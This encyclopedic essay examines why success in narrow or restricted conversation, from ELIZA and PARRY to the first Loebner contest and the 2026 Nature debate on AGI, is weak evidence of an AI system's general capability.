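# Why success in narrow conversation misleads judgments of general AI capability

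## What people conclude from a good conversation

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Chatbots have existed since the mid-1960s, and from the start some people who had a good conversation with one concluded that it could do much more than talk. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have long asked how much a conversation shows about a machine's other abilities. The question matters to forecasters, legislators and anyone else who has to judge a system's capability from the outside.

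In *A Turing Test Passed*, Daniel Bobrow describes an early case at the technology firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN). A vice president came to the computer room one Saturday morning, hoping to use the machine for a sales demonstration, and found a teletype (a typewriter wired to a computer) with a note asking people to type their messages there. He thought he was typing to Bobrow at home, but he was typing to a copy of ELIZA, a program that imitates a psychotherapist. (It was probably the near-copy that, according to *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), Bernie Cosell of BBN wrote soon after the original appeared in 1966.) When the vice president explained that he might make some extra sales, the program printed a question about why he wasn't sure. When he asked whether there was any reason he couldn't use the computer, it printed a request to hear more about his customers. He then typed a demand for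 a phone call but left off the full stop that would have triggered a reply. Getting no answer, he phoned Bobrow, waking him, and asked why he was being so "snotty". It took Bobrow a while to persuade him that he had been arguing with a computer.

The program had conversed well enough to pass for a particular colleague. It could not have told the vice president whether the computer was free or given him time on it, which was all he wanted. He blamed the useless answers on rudeness rather than inability, because he assumed that a person who could write those sentences had surely understood the request.

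The reasoning has three steps:

1. The machine talked well in this conversation.
2. A person who talked so well would be able in general.
3. So the machine is able in general.

A system is "able in general", or has general capability, if it can do a wide range of tasks well, including tasks it was not prepared for. The second step is roughly true of people, who rely on it in job interviews, because adults who talk fluently usually also have knowledge, reasoning ability and some practical competence. It applies to a machine only if the machine's abilities occur together in the same way, and the conversation itself does not show that they do. The conclusion may still be true. The leading systems of 2026 talk well and also do much difficult work, though the work itself is the best evidence that they can do it.

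### Turing's game and Turing's forecast

The British mathematician Alan Turing established conversation as a test of machine intelligence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with a game. In its first form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

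In what people now call the Turing test, a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a human. The judge compares two "witnesses", as Turing called them, one human and one machine, in the three-party form, and questions only one witness in the two-party form. Turing pointed out that examiners already use the two-party form with humans in the viva voce, or oral examination, to find out whether a student understands a subject or has merely learnt it "parrot fashion".

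Turing chose questions and answers because they suit "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His sample questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the sum of two five-digit numbers and a move in a chess endgame. The imagined witness declines to write the sonnet, takes thirty seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred, and finds the checkmate. A judge who can ask about anything can look for subjects that the machine's builders did not prepare for, and can also follow up on the answers. In Turing's imagined oral exam, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's line, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day. When the witness objects that nobody wants that comparison, the examiner replies that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind being compared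 to it. Each question depends on the answer before it, so a stock of prepared replies would soon run out.

Turing deliberately limited what the judge could test because he wanted to separate intellectual from physical capacities. Witnesses may brag about their strength or heroism as much as they like, but the judge "cannot demand practical demonstrations". A witness can add numbers or play chess within the conversation, but much other work happens outside it, and the judge has only the witness's word about that work, even in the least restricted version of the game.

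In the same paper, Turing also made a forecast. He believed that in about fifty years, or by about 2000, machines would play the game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. The game itself has no time limit or fixed percentage, and its standard is how often judges err when a man plays against a woman. The forecast's threshold is lenient, because guessing would be right half the time and a machine could meet the threshold even if judges identified it in seven games of ten.

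In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot calls it a myth that Turing predicted machines would pass his test by 2000, though writers often read his forecast that way. She cites a 1952 BBC radio discussion in which Turing put success with "no questions barred" at least 100 years away. The obvious reading is that he considered five minutes with an average judge a far easier test than unlimited questioning, though second thoughts may explain some of the gap between the two dates.

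Whether Turing meant anyone to run his test is disputed. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, argues that it was a thought experiment, since Turing kept changing its conditions, but adds that today's language models pass it anyway. Gonçalves also recalls Turing's 1948 remark that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself, a point ELIZA soon illustrated.

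### ELIZA and its users

In *ELIZA* (1966), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a program whose replies come from a script, a list of keywords with rules attached. The largest list he had tried by then held about 50 keywords.

Suppose a user types "My neighbour never answers my letters." The program picks out "my" as a keyword and swaps first-person words for second-person ones, which gives "your neighbour never answers your letters". One rule for that keyword keeps everything from the first "your" onward, and another adds "Why do you say" to the front, so the program prints "Why do you say your neighbour never answers your letters?" If the user had complained about a toaster instead, it would have printed "Why do you say your toaster never answers your letters?", because none of these rules depend on what a neighbour or a toaster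 is.

Two other features make it harder to notice that the replies are mechanical. Each template has several stock openings, and the program uses all of them before repeating one. When a sentence contains no keyword, the program prints a noncommittal reply such as "Please go on", or sometimes a transformed version of an earlier sentence that it has stored, such as "Earlier you said your neighbour never answers your letters." To the user, the program then seems to have been thinking about what they said.

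Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a psychotherapist because a therapist can "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. The patient supplies the knowledge and the reasoning, then credits the therapist with them. Weizenbaum found that ELIZA worked best when users were told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist.

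Weizenbaum reported that some users of ELIZA were "very hard to convince" that the program was not human. *The Limits of Computation* quotes his later writing, in which he said he was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the program, and that very short exposures to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The University of St Andrews' lecture slide *Joseph Weizenbaum*, which covers his 1976 book, lists other reactions. People wanted to be alone with the program, therapists proposed automated therapy, and some people believed that ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding natural language. This last belief is a nearly pure example of the three-step inference, because people had concluded from one kind of conversation that a machine could understand language in general.

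These are one man's observations, and he gave no count of how many users reacted this way. In the 1966 paper he proposed experiments to learn more, including one on what people would come to believe about the program if they knew from the start that they were talking to a machine. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum's real purpose in building the program was to study how people interpret machines, though he never ran the studies. It traces this interest to his 1962 article about a simple program for the board game gomoku. In that article he suggested, with some sarcasm, scoring the author of an "intelligent" program by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they take to catch on, a formula that doesn't measure what the program can do.

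People now use the term "ELIZA effect" for this tendency to credit a program with understanding because its replies resemble a person's. In 1995 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described it as reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into a computer's strings of words. The vice president at BBN thought he was dealing with a human, but users who know they are talking to a program can also overrate what it understands. In Shrager's view, this is not a sign of foolishness. People constantly fill gaps to make sense of one another, usually correctly, and they do the same with a machine.

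Weizenbaum proposed judging a subject by whether it can "draw valid conclusions" from what it is told, rather than by whether it can continue a conversation. If a user says that he is not married and later mentions his wife, a listener who understands will guess that he is divorced or widowed, or at least confused. ELIZA could chat indefinitely, but it could not make this connection because it discarded nearly everything that users typed.

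### What a test leaves out

The conditions of a conversation can make it much easier for a machine to do well. A task restriction is any limit on topic, permitted questions, time or required action that makes passing a test easier than having the ability it is said to show. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out why such limits matter after serving as a referee at the first Loebner Prize contest in 1991, a public Turing test in which each conversation was limited to one topic.

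Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, distinguishes a domain, such as finance, from a task, such as withdrawing money from a bank account. An observer can check whether the right sum came out of the right account, but "talk about finance" is not a task. A program might keep up such talk by turning the customer's remarks into questions, as ELIZA did, and still be unable to process a withdrawal. A cash machine can process withdrawals without any conversation.

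Naming a topic does not limit a conversation very well. Shieber describes referees trying to decide what a judge could fairly ask about Washington, DC. Questions about zoos seemed acceptable, but it was unclear whether the marmosets in the Washington zoo still counted as part of the topic. Honest questions about almost any subject soon lead outside it. To protect a program, organisers have to restrict the questions as well as the topic, and the contest did so by forbidding "trickery or guile".

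Five things in particular are open to restriction:

- the topic, which lets a builder prepare for one subject and ignore the rest;
- the permitted questions, which may exclude nonsense, repetition and puzzles, the very questions that would expose a program like ELIZA;
- the time, since a short conversation gives a judge few chances to follow up or to catch a contradiction;
- the choice of judges, because people who know how such programs work also know where they tend to fail;
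- the required action, since a witness that only has to talk about a job never has to do it.

Turing's own proposals contain some of these restrictions. His forecast allows five minutes of questioning, he wanted judges who were not experts on machines, and his game rules out practical demonstrations. Shieber quotes a reviewer who adds that the judge must know that one of the witnesses is a machine. The vice president at BBN did not know he might be talking to a machine, so he never tried to find out. Restrictions can also be informal. ELIZA's users could have asked it about the fishing fleet or the price of bread, but few people ask a therapist such questions.

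A restricted test can still be useful, depending on what someone claims it shows. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. An hour of chat with ELIZA is a fair test of whether a therapist script can keep a person typing, but a very poor test of understanding, because a program can do well at it without understanding anything. Recruiting a thousand more users would give a more exact figure for how many people the program holds or fools, but that figure still wouldn't measure understanding. Similarly, a thousand correct withdrawals are good evidence that a program can handle withdrawals but weak evidence that it could advise on a mortgage. Turing's unrestricted game is a much more plausible measure of general capability than a chat with ELIZA, since the judge may ask for almost anything a person can do in writing, though philosophers have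 argued since 1950 about whether that is enough.

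## Arguments about what conversation can prove

Much of the philosophical debate over the Turing test is about whether a machine that passed would have to be intelligent, whatever went on inside it. Anyone judging a real system usually needs to know only how far a good conversation should raise their opinion of what else the system can do. Some famous objections to the test refute the claim that passing proves intelligence but do little to weaken conversation as evidence, since a result can be strong evidence without being proof.

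### Dennett's quick probe

In *Can Machines Think?*, first published in 1985, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2004) defended the imitation game as a "quick probe", a small, easy test that stands in for many others that nobody has time to run. He assumed that anything that could win the game against a determined judge could also do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things.

He compared it to a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. None of these things makes a city great, but a city that offers all of them almost certainly offers much else. The test fails if a small town learns what is on the list, because the town could hire some musicians, a few athletes and a cook, rent a cheap Rembrandt, and pass without becoming a great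 city.

Builders cannot prepare in this way for a Turing test, because the judge can ask anything. Dennett tried such open questioning on CYRUS, a program that answered questions as if it were Cyrus Vance, the former US Secretary of State. CYRUS handled many questions about Vance's travels and meetings well. But when Dennett asked whether it had ever met a female head of state, it could not answer yes or no, because it could not connect the politicians in its memory with the fact that some of them were women. An observer who asked only the questions its builders expected would have formed a much higher opinion of it.

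Dennett therefore objected to "tacit restrictions on the lines of questioning". In a passage that Shieber quotes, he blamed them for "drastic overestimation of the powers of actually existing computer systems". He later headed the committee behind the 1991 Loebner contest, whose rules included such restrictions because no program of the time had a chance without them.

Dennett's argument is strong for the test he had in mind but gives little support to most of the tests that people actually run. A judge who spends five minutes on hobbies and the weather learns almost nothing about a machine's other abilities. The argument also rests on the factual assumption that a machine can't converse well without those abilities. That assumption is false if builders can produce conversational skill without them, and only research on which abilities occur together in AI systems can settle whether they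 have.

### Block's stored conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that even a perfect conversationalist might have no intelligence at all. He first removes the judge from the Turing test, because judges err in both directions. ELIZA fooled some people, and a prejudiced judge might reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style. Block asks instead whether a system has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. This standard is harder than that of any actual contest, because it includes questions the judge didn't think of.

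He then imagines a machine that meets it. A large team of programmers writes out every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies in character, the team might choose those Block's Aunt Bertha would have given. When the user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that open with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the user answers, the machine looks for conversations that open with those three lines, and it continues this way until the hour is up. It always has a sensible reply, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer had already thought of every joke it prints.

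Block supports this with a story about chess. Jones plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves into the other game, a trick he read about in a comic book. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so his results are no evidence of his own ability. But Block thinks a machine that people designed would have intelligence of its own if it had general methods for learning and solving problems, just as people have their own intelligence despite all that their parents did for them.

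Nobody could build the store of conversations, though, because by Block's rough calculation it would have to hold far more of them than there are particles in the universe. He takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words and makes the admittedly arbitrary assumption that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's test might run to 100 such sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

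Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. This works against defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, because a single imaginable counterexample refutes a definition. But it doesn't weaken the use of a good conversation as evidence of intelligence, just as a blood test is still useful to doctors who can imagine a universe in which healthy blood gives the same reading.

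Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated how long a conversation must be before no physically possible store could hold all the plausible versions of it. English text carries about one bit per character, so the number of things a judge might plausibly type roughly doubles with each extra character. Shieber put the storage capacity of the accessible universe at no more than 10¹⁸⁴ bits and rounded up to 10²⁰⁰ for safety. The number of plausible inputs passes that figure after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if he had underestimated the universe's capacity by a thousand orders of magnitude, 800 words would be enough.

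A judge can ask only a tiny share of the possible questions, so Shieber also has to justify using the replies the judge saw to infer how the machine would answer the rest. He compares this to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red patch. If three-quarters of a large number of darts land on red, the patch probably covers most of the board. Similarly, if a machine can cope with fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning, the chance that it copes with more than three-quarters of 100 random ones is at most about 1 in 500. With 1,000 random ones, that limit falls to about 1 in 10²⁷.

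This reasoning assumes that judges choose their questions at random, but real judges tend to ask about the same few familiar subjects. The calculation also rules out only a machine that has memorised everything, and Shieber says that he has answered Block's argument without showing that the test is sufficient. Block had already sketched a less demanding design, which combined a modest store of conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. It was meant to do only as well as ordinary people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. No law of physics rules out that machine, and an incurious judge might well fail to expose it in a short chat.

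In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) complains that Block's example has led many people to suppose that clever programmers always have tricks for faking intelligence, so that passing the Turing test would be no evidence of it at all. The example can't support this broader conclusion, because it works only if the table is complete. McDermott adds that software could in principle generate such a table from a working model of a mind, in which case it isn't even obvious that the table lacks intelligence.

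Shieber's argument implies that a conversation is convincing evidence only to someone who knows how the questions were chosen. If the questioner keeps to subjects the program handles well, someone who only reads the transcript can't distinguish it from that of a fair test. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo" and thinks the only way to be sure of avoiding one is to ask the questions oneself.

### Performance and competence

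Block's machine is an extreme case of a common situation, in which a system performs well but has much less general ability than a person who performed equally well would have. In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave an everyday example of how people judge ability from performance. A traveller asks a stranger for directions, gets a confident and sensible answer, and assumes that the stranger can also explain how to pay on the bus, an assumption that is usually right about people.

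A person who can label a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park can also say roughly how far someone can throw a Frisbee, whether anyone can eat one, and whether a three-month-old can play. The programs that produced such labels in 2017 couldn't answer these or any other questions, because they could only label images.

Brooks distinguishes performance, which is what a system did, from competence, which is the wider ability we would expect of a person who did the same thing. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) used chess to show how much the two can differ. Dozens of laptop programs already outranked every human player in history, but none could explain to a pupil why a certain type of move is good, which any decent human player can do.

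The distinction between performance and competence is sound, but Brooks applies it too confidently. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, "cannot reason at all", and that people who credit them with reasoning will badly mispredict how well the technology works. Judged by how well it predicts, his own view has done badly. Language models have since reached gold-medal standard in academic olympiads and solved open problems in mathematics, and current chatbots can answer all the Frisbee questions. The gap between performance and competence varies between systems and over time, so it has to be measured in each case.

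A related mistake is to see a machine take a first step towards a goal and conclude that the remaining steps will follow in the same way. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this the first-step fallacy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made it one of his main charges against AI research, and compared it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by carrying on. Fluent talk about a small subject, such as the program SHRDLU's conversations about toy blocks around 1970, tempts people to make the same mistake.

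Bar-Hillel had seen machine translation researchers solve many problems in the first few years and expect to solve the rest. In *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959), he told the US Office of Naval Research that fully automatic, high-quality translation was an unreasonable goal. A year later he gave the example "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child's toy box. A translator has to know that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought that no program could use such knowledge, but language models now translate the sentence correctly.

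Dreyfus was right that the early successes were poor evidence but wrong about what was possible. Optimists made mistakes too. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty for one to beat the champion. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the MIT computer scientist Seymour Papert replied that failing to imagine how a program could do something doesn't prove that no program can. Early success is weak evidence of how much work remains, and that uncertainty doesn't support sceptics' claims that the goal is unreachable any more than enthusiasts' claims that it is close.

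### How far a pass should move belief

These arguments depend largely on how often a machine without general capability would pass. Dennett thinks it would almost never pass if the questioning were unrestricted. Block's machine shows that passing is possible. Brooks's examples suggest that such a machine would pass quite often on many impressive single tasks.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the claim is false. To update a belief in the claim, one converts its probability to odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts back.

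Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system has general capability and an 80% chance that it is narrow, so the odds that it is general are 0.25. Suppose also that general systems pass a certain conversation test 90% of the time, since even a capable system may make mistakes. All the percentages in this example are assumed.

| | Lenient test | Demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| General systems that pass (assumed) | 90% | 90% |
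| Narrow systems that pass (assumed) | 70% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | about 1.3 | 18 |
| Belief that the system is general, after a pass | about 24% | about 82% |
| Belief that the system is general, after a failure | about 8% | about 3% |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 systems, 200 are general and 800 are narrow. If 180 general systems and 560 narrow ones pass the lenient test, only 180 of the 740 that pass, or about 24%, are general. If the same 180 general systems and just 40 narrow ones pass the demanding test, 180 of the 220 that pass, or about 82%, are general.

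General systems do equally well on both tests, so the difference between the tests comes entirely from how often narrow systems pass. News reports that a system "passed" almost never include that rate. A high pass rate for the system itself doesn't make up for the omission, because every system does well on an easy test. Failing the lenient test is more informative than passing it, since a failure cuts the belief that the system is general from 20% to about 8%, while a pass raises it by only four points.

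The ratio also depends on whether the system was built for the test. *The flawed Turing test*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a pass is stronger evidence of general ability if the system wasn't designed to pass. A builder who aims at the test can concentrate on whatever the judges notice, which raises the share of narrow systems that pass.

### The 2026 exchange in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a forceful case from AI's behaviour that it does. The four academics, who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They require breadth, across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance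 within each field.

They then reject demands that no human meets. A generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every subject, work like a brain or surpass human beings. They think much of the scepticism about AI comes from asking more of machines than of people.

Their positive argument is that we never look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We judge by what they say and do, and although no single test is decisive, the evidence accumulates. Johnson, in the University of California's account of the article, describes three levels of evidence:

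- the Turing-test level, which includes basic literacy and adequate conversation;
- the expert level, which includes gold medals in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning;
- the superhuman level, which calls for revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues argue that the leading language models had already reached the expert level, and that almost no human reaches the superhuman level. Conversation is therefore only a small part of their case, even though GPT-4.5 had by then passed for human in 73% of its games in a Turing test.

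Chen and colleagues also answer several objections. They argue that language models don't need bodies to be intelligent, because we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. They compare models that don't set their own goals to the Oracle of Delphi, assuming it answered only when asked. Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. They compare models' confident falsehoods to people's false memories. Some critics say models have no inner picture of the world, but Chen and colleagues say that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different.

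In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a reply published in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus discuss the meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened it to mean good scores on well-known tests. Developers can train a system on those tests or on very similar material, and the system may then do worse in real settings that differ only slightly. In one study of medical AI, small changes made accurate models unstable.

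Another argument is that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason flexibly. In a more recent experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give firm ratings.

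Chen and colleagues' strongest argument is the breadth of the evidence. A narrow system might hold a conversation, but it is much less likely to also solve olympiad problems and answer PhD-level questions in several sciences. Later results also support their case. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down the mathematical results of early 2026 as solutions to isolated problems, some of which had stayed open because few people had worked on them. AI systems have since solved central problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, so a lack of attention to the problems no longer explains AI's record in mathematics.

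The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin points out that when we judge a person, we already know a great deal about how humans come to say what they say. A glance is enough to identify fruit in a grocer's shop, but it would not be if we knew that many people had been working hard to make things that merely look like fruit. So treating a machine's answers more cautiously than a person's is not simply prejudice. Maudlin goes further, using Block's table to argue that no output alone could establish intelligence. Even if he is right, success at many hard tasks can still be evidence of intelligence without proving it.

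With the numbers assumed above, about twelve passes on the lenient test would together be as strong as one pass on the demanding test, but only if the passes are independent. This means that a narrow system that passed one test would be no more likely than other narrow systems to pass the next. If a system passes all twelve because it is familiar with the same published test material, those passes may provide little more evidence than one. The expert-level evidence is more varied than that, but the strengths of the individual results still shouldn't simply be multiplied together.

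The best part of the reply by Quattrociocchi and colleagues is the evidence about unstable medical models and misplaced confidence, because it concerns conditions that the standard tests leave out. Their appeal to hidden processes adds less than they suppose. A difference in process matters to a user or a forecaster when it produces different behaviour somewhere, and their best example, the news-source experiment, is a difference in behaviour. Their economic evidence is weaker still. They cite a forecast that AI will raise overall productivity by no more than 0.66% in ten years, but firms may be slow to use a capable system for many reasons, and Chen and colleagues reasonably deny that profitability measures intelligence.

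Some of the disagreement is only about what "intelligence" means. *Turing cycles*, a short reply to the *Nature* article, calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the article's question is yes in one sense and no in another. Chen and colleagues are not quite consistent in how they use the term. As the commenter Daniel Story notes at Daily Nous, they define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call it human-centred bias to require control of a body.

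The remaining factual disagreement is about unfamiliar work. Quattrociocchi and colleagues predict that a system with excellent scores will often fail when a task changes slightly or the information is incomplete. Chen and colleagues' case would be much weaker if the best current systems failed in these conditions much more often than competent people do. Researchers can test this by altering tasks, withholding information and counting how often systems and people fail, but even a long, pleasant conversation with a system would do little to settle it.

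## Imitation tests and contests from 1972 to 2019

In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford University ran one of the first imitation tests. They built PARRY, a program that imitated a patient with paranoia, and asked experts to tell its interviews from those of real patients. They then repeated the test with a version that chose its replies at random, to see whether a much cruder program would pass.

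### PARRY and the psychiatrists

PARRY was more elaborate than ELIZA. It checked each sentence for signs that the interviewer meant harm. An insult raised a variable labelled "anger", a threat raised "fear", and either one raised "mistrust", while friendly or neutral remarks lowered all three. The program then picked a ready-made reply that suited the topic and the current levels. If it recognised nothing in a sentence, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the old topic or started a new one. A "strong" version expressed delusions about the Mafia, while a "weak" version expressed only suspicion.

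Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a hospitalised patient by teletype. Nobody told them beforehand that one of the two might be a program. Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) explain in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes* that judges who know a program is involved ask questions meant to expose it instead of questions about paranoia. A member of the team also corrected the spelling in the interviewers' messages before they reached PARRY, which could not handle typing errors.

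Colby's group then mailed pairs of transcripts, one from PARRY and one from a patient, to 100 psychiatrists and asked which was which. Twenty-one of the 41 who replied were right, as were 32 of 67 computer scientists who answered the same question. Both results were close to chance, as Colby and Hilf (1972) reported in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients…?* They added that PARRY would fail if expert judges could conduct the interviews themselves. The judges in this study could only read the answers to questions that unsuspecting doctors had chosen.

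PARRY's persona helped it even more than the choice of questions. A judge who gets an irrelevant answer from an ordinary witness suspects that the witness hasn't understood, but a paranoid patient might also be evading the question. Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974) records the psychiatrists' comments as they worked. One asked PARRY whether it had been actively trying to avoid the underworld, and it replied that no one has any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist recognised a non sequitur, but thought the patient might have become so defensive that he had decided not to answer directly. Earlier in the same interview, the psychiatrist had asked "How do you mean?", got the reply "Shouldn't I be?", and concluded that his question hadn't worked very well.

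The persona did not hide every failure. Three clinicians who met early versions of PARRY diagnosed brain damage, and Colby's group attributed the diagnosis to the program's poor understanding of what people typed. But these clinicians also missed the real cause, because they took the program's faults for a patient's symptoms.

Colby's group also asked judges to rate how paranoid each interviewee was. Of 41 judges, 15 rated PARRY as more paranoid than the patient, 20 rated the patient as more paranoid, and six rated them equally. Colby and colleagues took this near-balance as support for the simulation, but much of it came from combining two versions of PARRY, one too paranoid and the other not paranoid enough. Judges rated the strong version more paranoid than the patient by 11 to two, and the weak version less paranoid by 18 to four. The ratings do show that the team could adjust how paranoid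 PARRY seemed, which is a real achievement for a model of an illness but is different from passing for a patient.

RANDOM-PARRY printed PARRY's stock replies in random order, whatever the interviewer typed. In *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (1973), Colby and Hilf report that 69 psychiatrists compared its transcripts with patients' transcripts, and 34 correctly identified the program. RANDOM-PARRY therefore deceived 51% of its judges, compared with 49% for PARRY. The likelihood ratio is about 1, so deceiving a judge in this test was no evidence that a program took account of what the interviewer typed. The draft chapter also concludes that a test is probably weak if a poor model passes it.

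Rating scales worked much better. On a scale of thought disorder from 0 to 9, psychiatrists gave RANDOM-PARRY 5.94 and the patients they compared it with 2.99. In a separate comparison, PARRY scored 3.78 and the patients 2.29. Judges could see that something was wrong with the replies, but they didn't use what they had noticed when asked which interviewee was the machine. In a later study of how well each interviewee understood language, the patients scored 7.42, the older PARRY 5.25 and a new version 5.48. The new version had closed about a tenth of the gap, which a pass-or-fail verdict can't show.

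Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, parodied the experiment by announcing a model of a patient who never responds, which would run on a typewriter with no computer attached. Colby's *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (1974) addresses the charge that people who see the program answer a few questions well will assume it can answer the great variety of questions a person can. Colby replied that PARRY did reasonably well at being paranoid and at being a patient, but failed at being a person because it knew too little. He also thought that asking judges to pick out the machine was not a stringent test, because over a teletype "almost anything is accepted as being human".

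### The first Loebner contest

The next well-known test let the judges ask their own questions, but restricted them in other ways. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, funded an annual prize, and the psychologist Robert Epstein organised the first contest at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. Shieber, a referee there, gives the fullest account.

The organisers planned for ten judges, six programs and four human witnesses. They recruited the judges and witnesses through a newspaper advertisement that asked for little beyond typing ability, and chose people with "no special expertise in computer science". On the day, rented computers failed, and after almost two hours of repairs only two human witnesses could take part. The organisers also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven to suit the journalists' deadlines.

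Each terminal had a single topic. The programs' topics were burgundy wines, dry martinis, small talk, problems in relationships, second-grade school subjects and "whimsical conversation". The human witnesses chose Shakespeare and women's clothing. The rules forbade "trickery or guile" and told judges to respond as they would to another person. Each judge ranked the eight witnesses from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people.

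On average the judges ranked both humans above all six programs. But in eight of their 60 decisions about programs (13%), the ten judges took a program for a human. Five of these errors involved the winner, Joseph Weintraub's whimsical program, two involved a program of Colby's about relationships, and one involved a simulated seven-year-old. The other three programs fooled nobody. Weintraub's program and the simulated child, which together accounted for six of the eight errors, had the best excuses for talking nonsense.

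Weintraub's program used much the same methods as ELIZA. When a judge mentioned the weather and asked for a joke, it printed a stock line about the weather and then turned one of the judge's own sentences into a question, often garbling the grammar. The garbled grammar would have looked like a fault in a discussion of burgundy, but it could pass for whimsy in whimsical conversation. Shieber called the strategy "PARRY's finesse" and thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding an elegant loophole.

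At the press conference afterwards, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. A person would probably ask what the gibberish meant, but a program that stores and recycles sentences may print it again. The referees had discussed this trick the night before, and Shieber pointed out that it broke the rule against trickery. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, which also broke the rule. Since the person who knew the program best could not think of a permitted way to unmask it, the judges' failure to do so was largely a result of the rules and is weak evidence of the program's ability.

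Three of the contest's ten judges also made the opposite mistake and took Cynthia Clay, a person who discussed Shakespeare, for a machine. Fewer judges mistook Colby's program for a person. At least one of the three reasoned that no human would know so much about Shakespeare. Clay's knowledge would have helped her in an exam, but it hurt her in a test of seeming human because the judge expected an ordinary member of the public.

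The judges knew that at least two witnesses were human, and after the equipment failed exactly two were. A judge who mistook one of them for a machine therefore had to call a program human to follow the instructions. Shieber thought this might explain one or two of the eight errors. Epstein agreed that the instructions could have forced an error in two cases, but noted that two judges had ignored the instructions and called only one witness human. He also pointed out that three of the five judges fooled by Weintraub's program had ranked it above at least one real person.

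Weintraub's program fooled half of the human panel, as one newspaper headline reported, but it was the best of six, and the average program fooled 1.3 judges in ten. Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test until Dennett, who headed the prize committee, threatened to sue. Epstein made the opposite mistake when he concluded from the poor entries that there had been little progress in 25 years. Almost all the entrants were amateurs, so their programs were not good evidence of what professional AI researchers had achieved.

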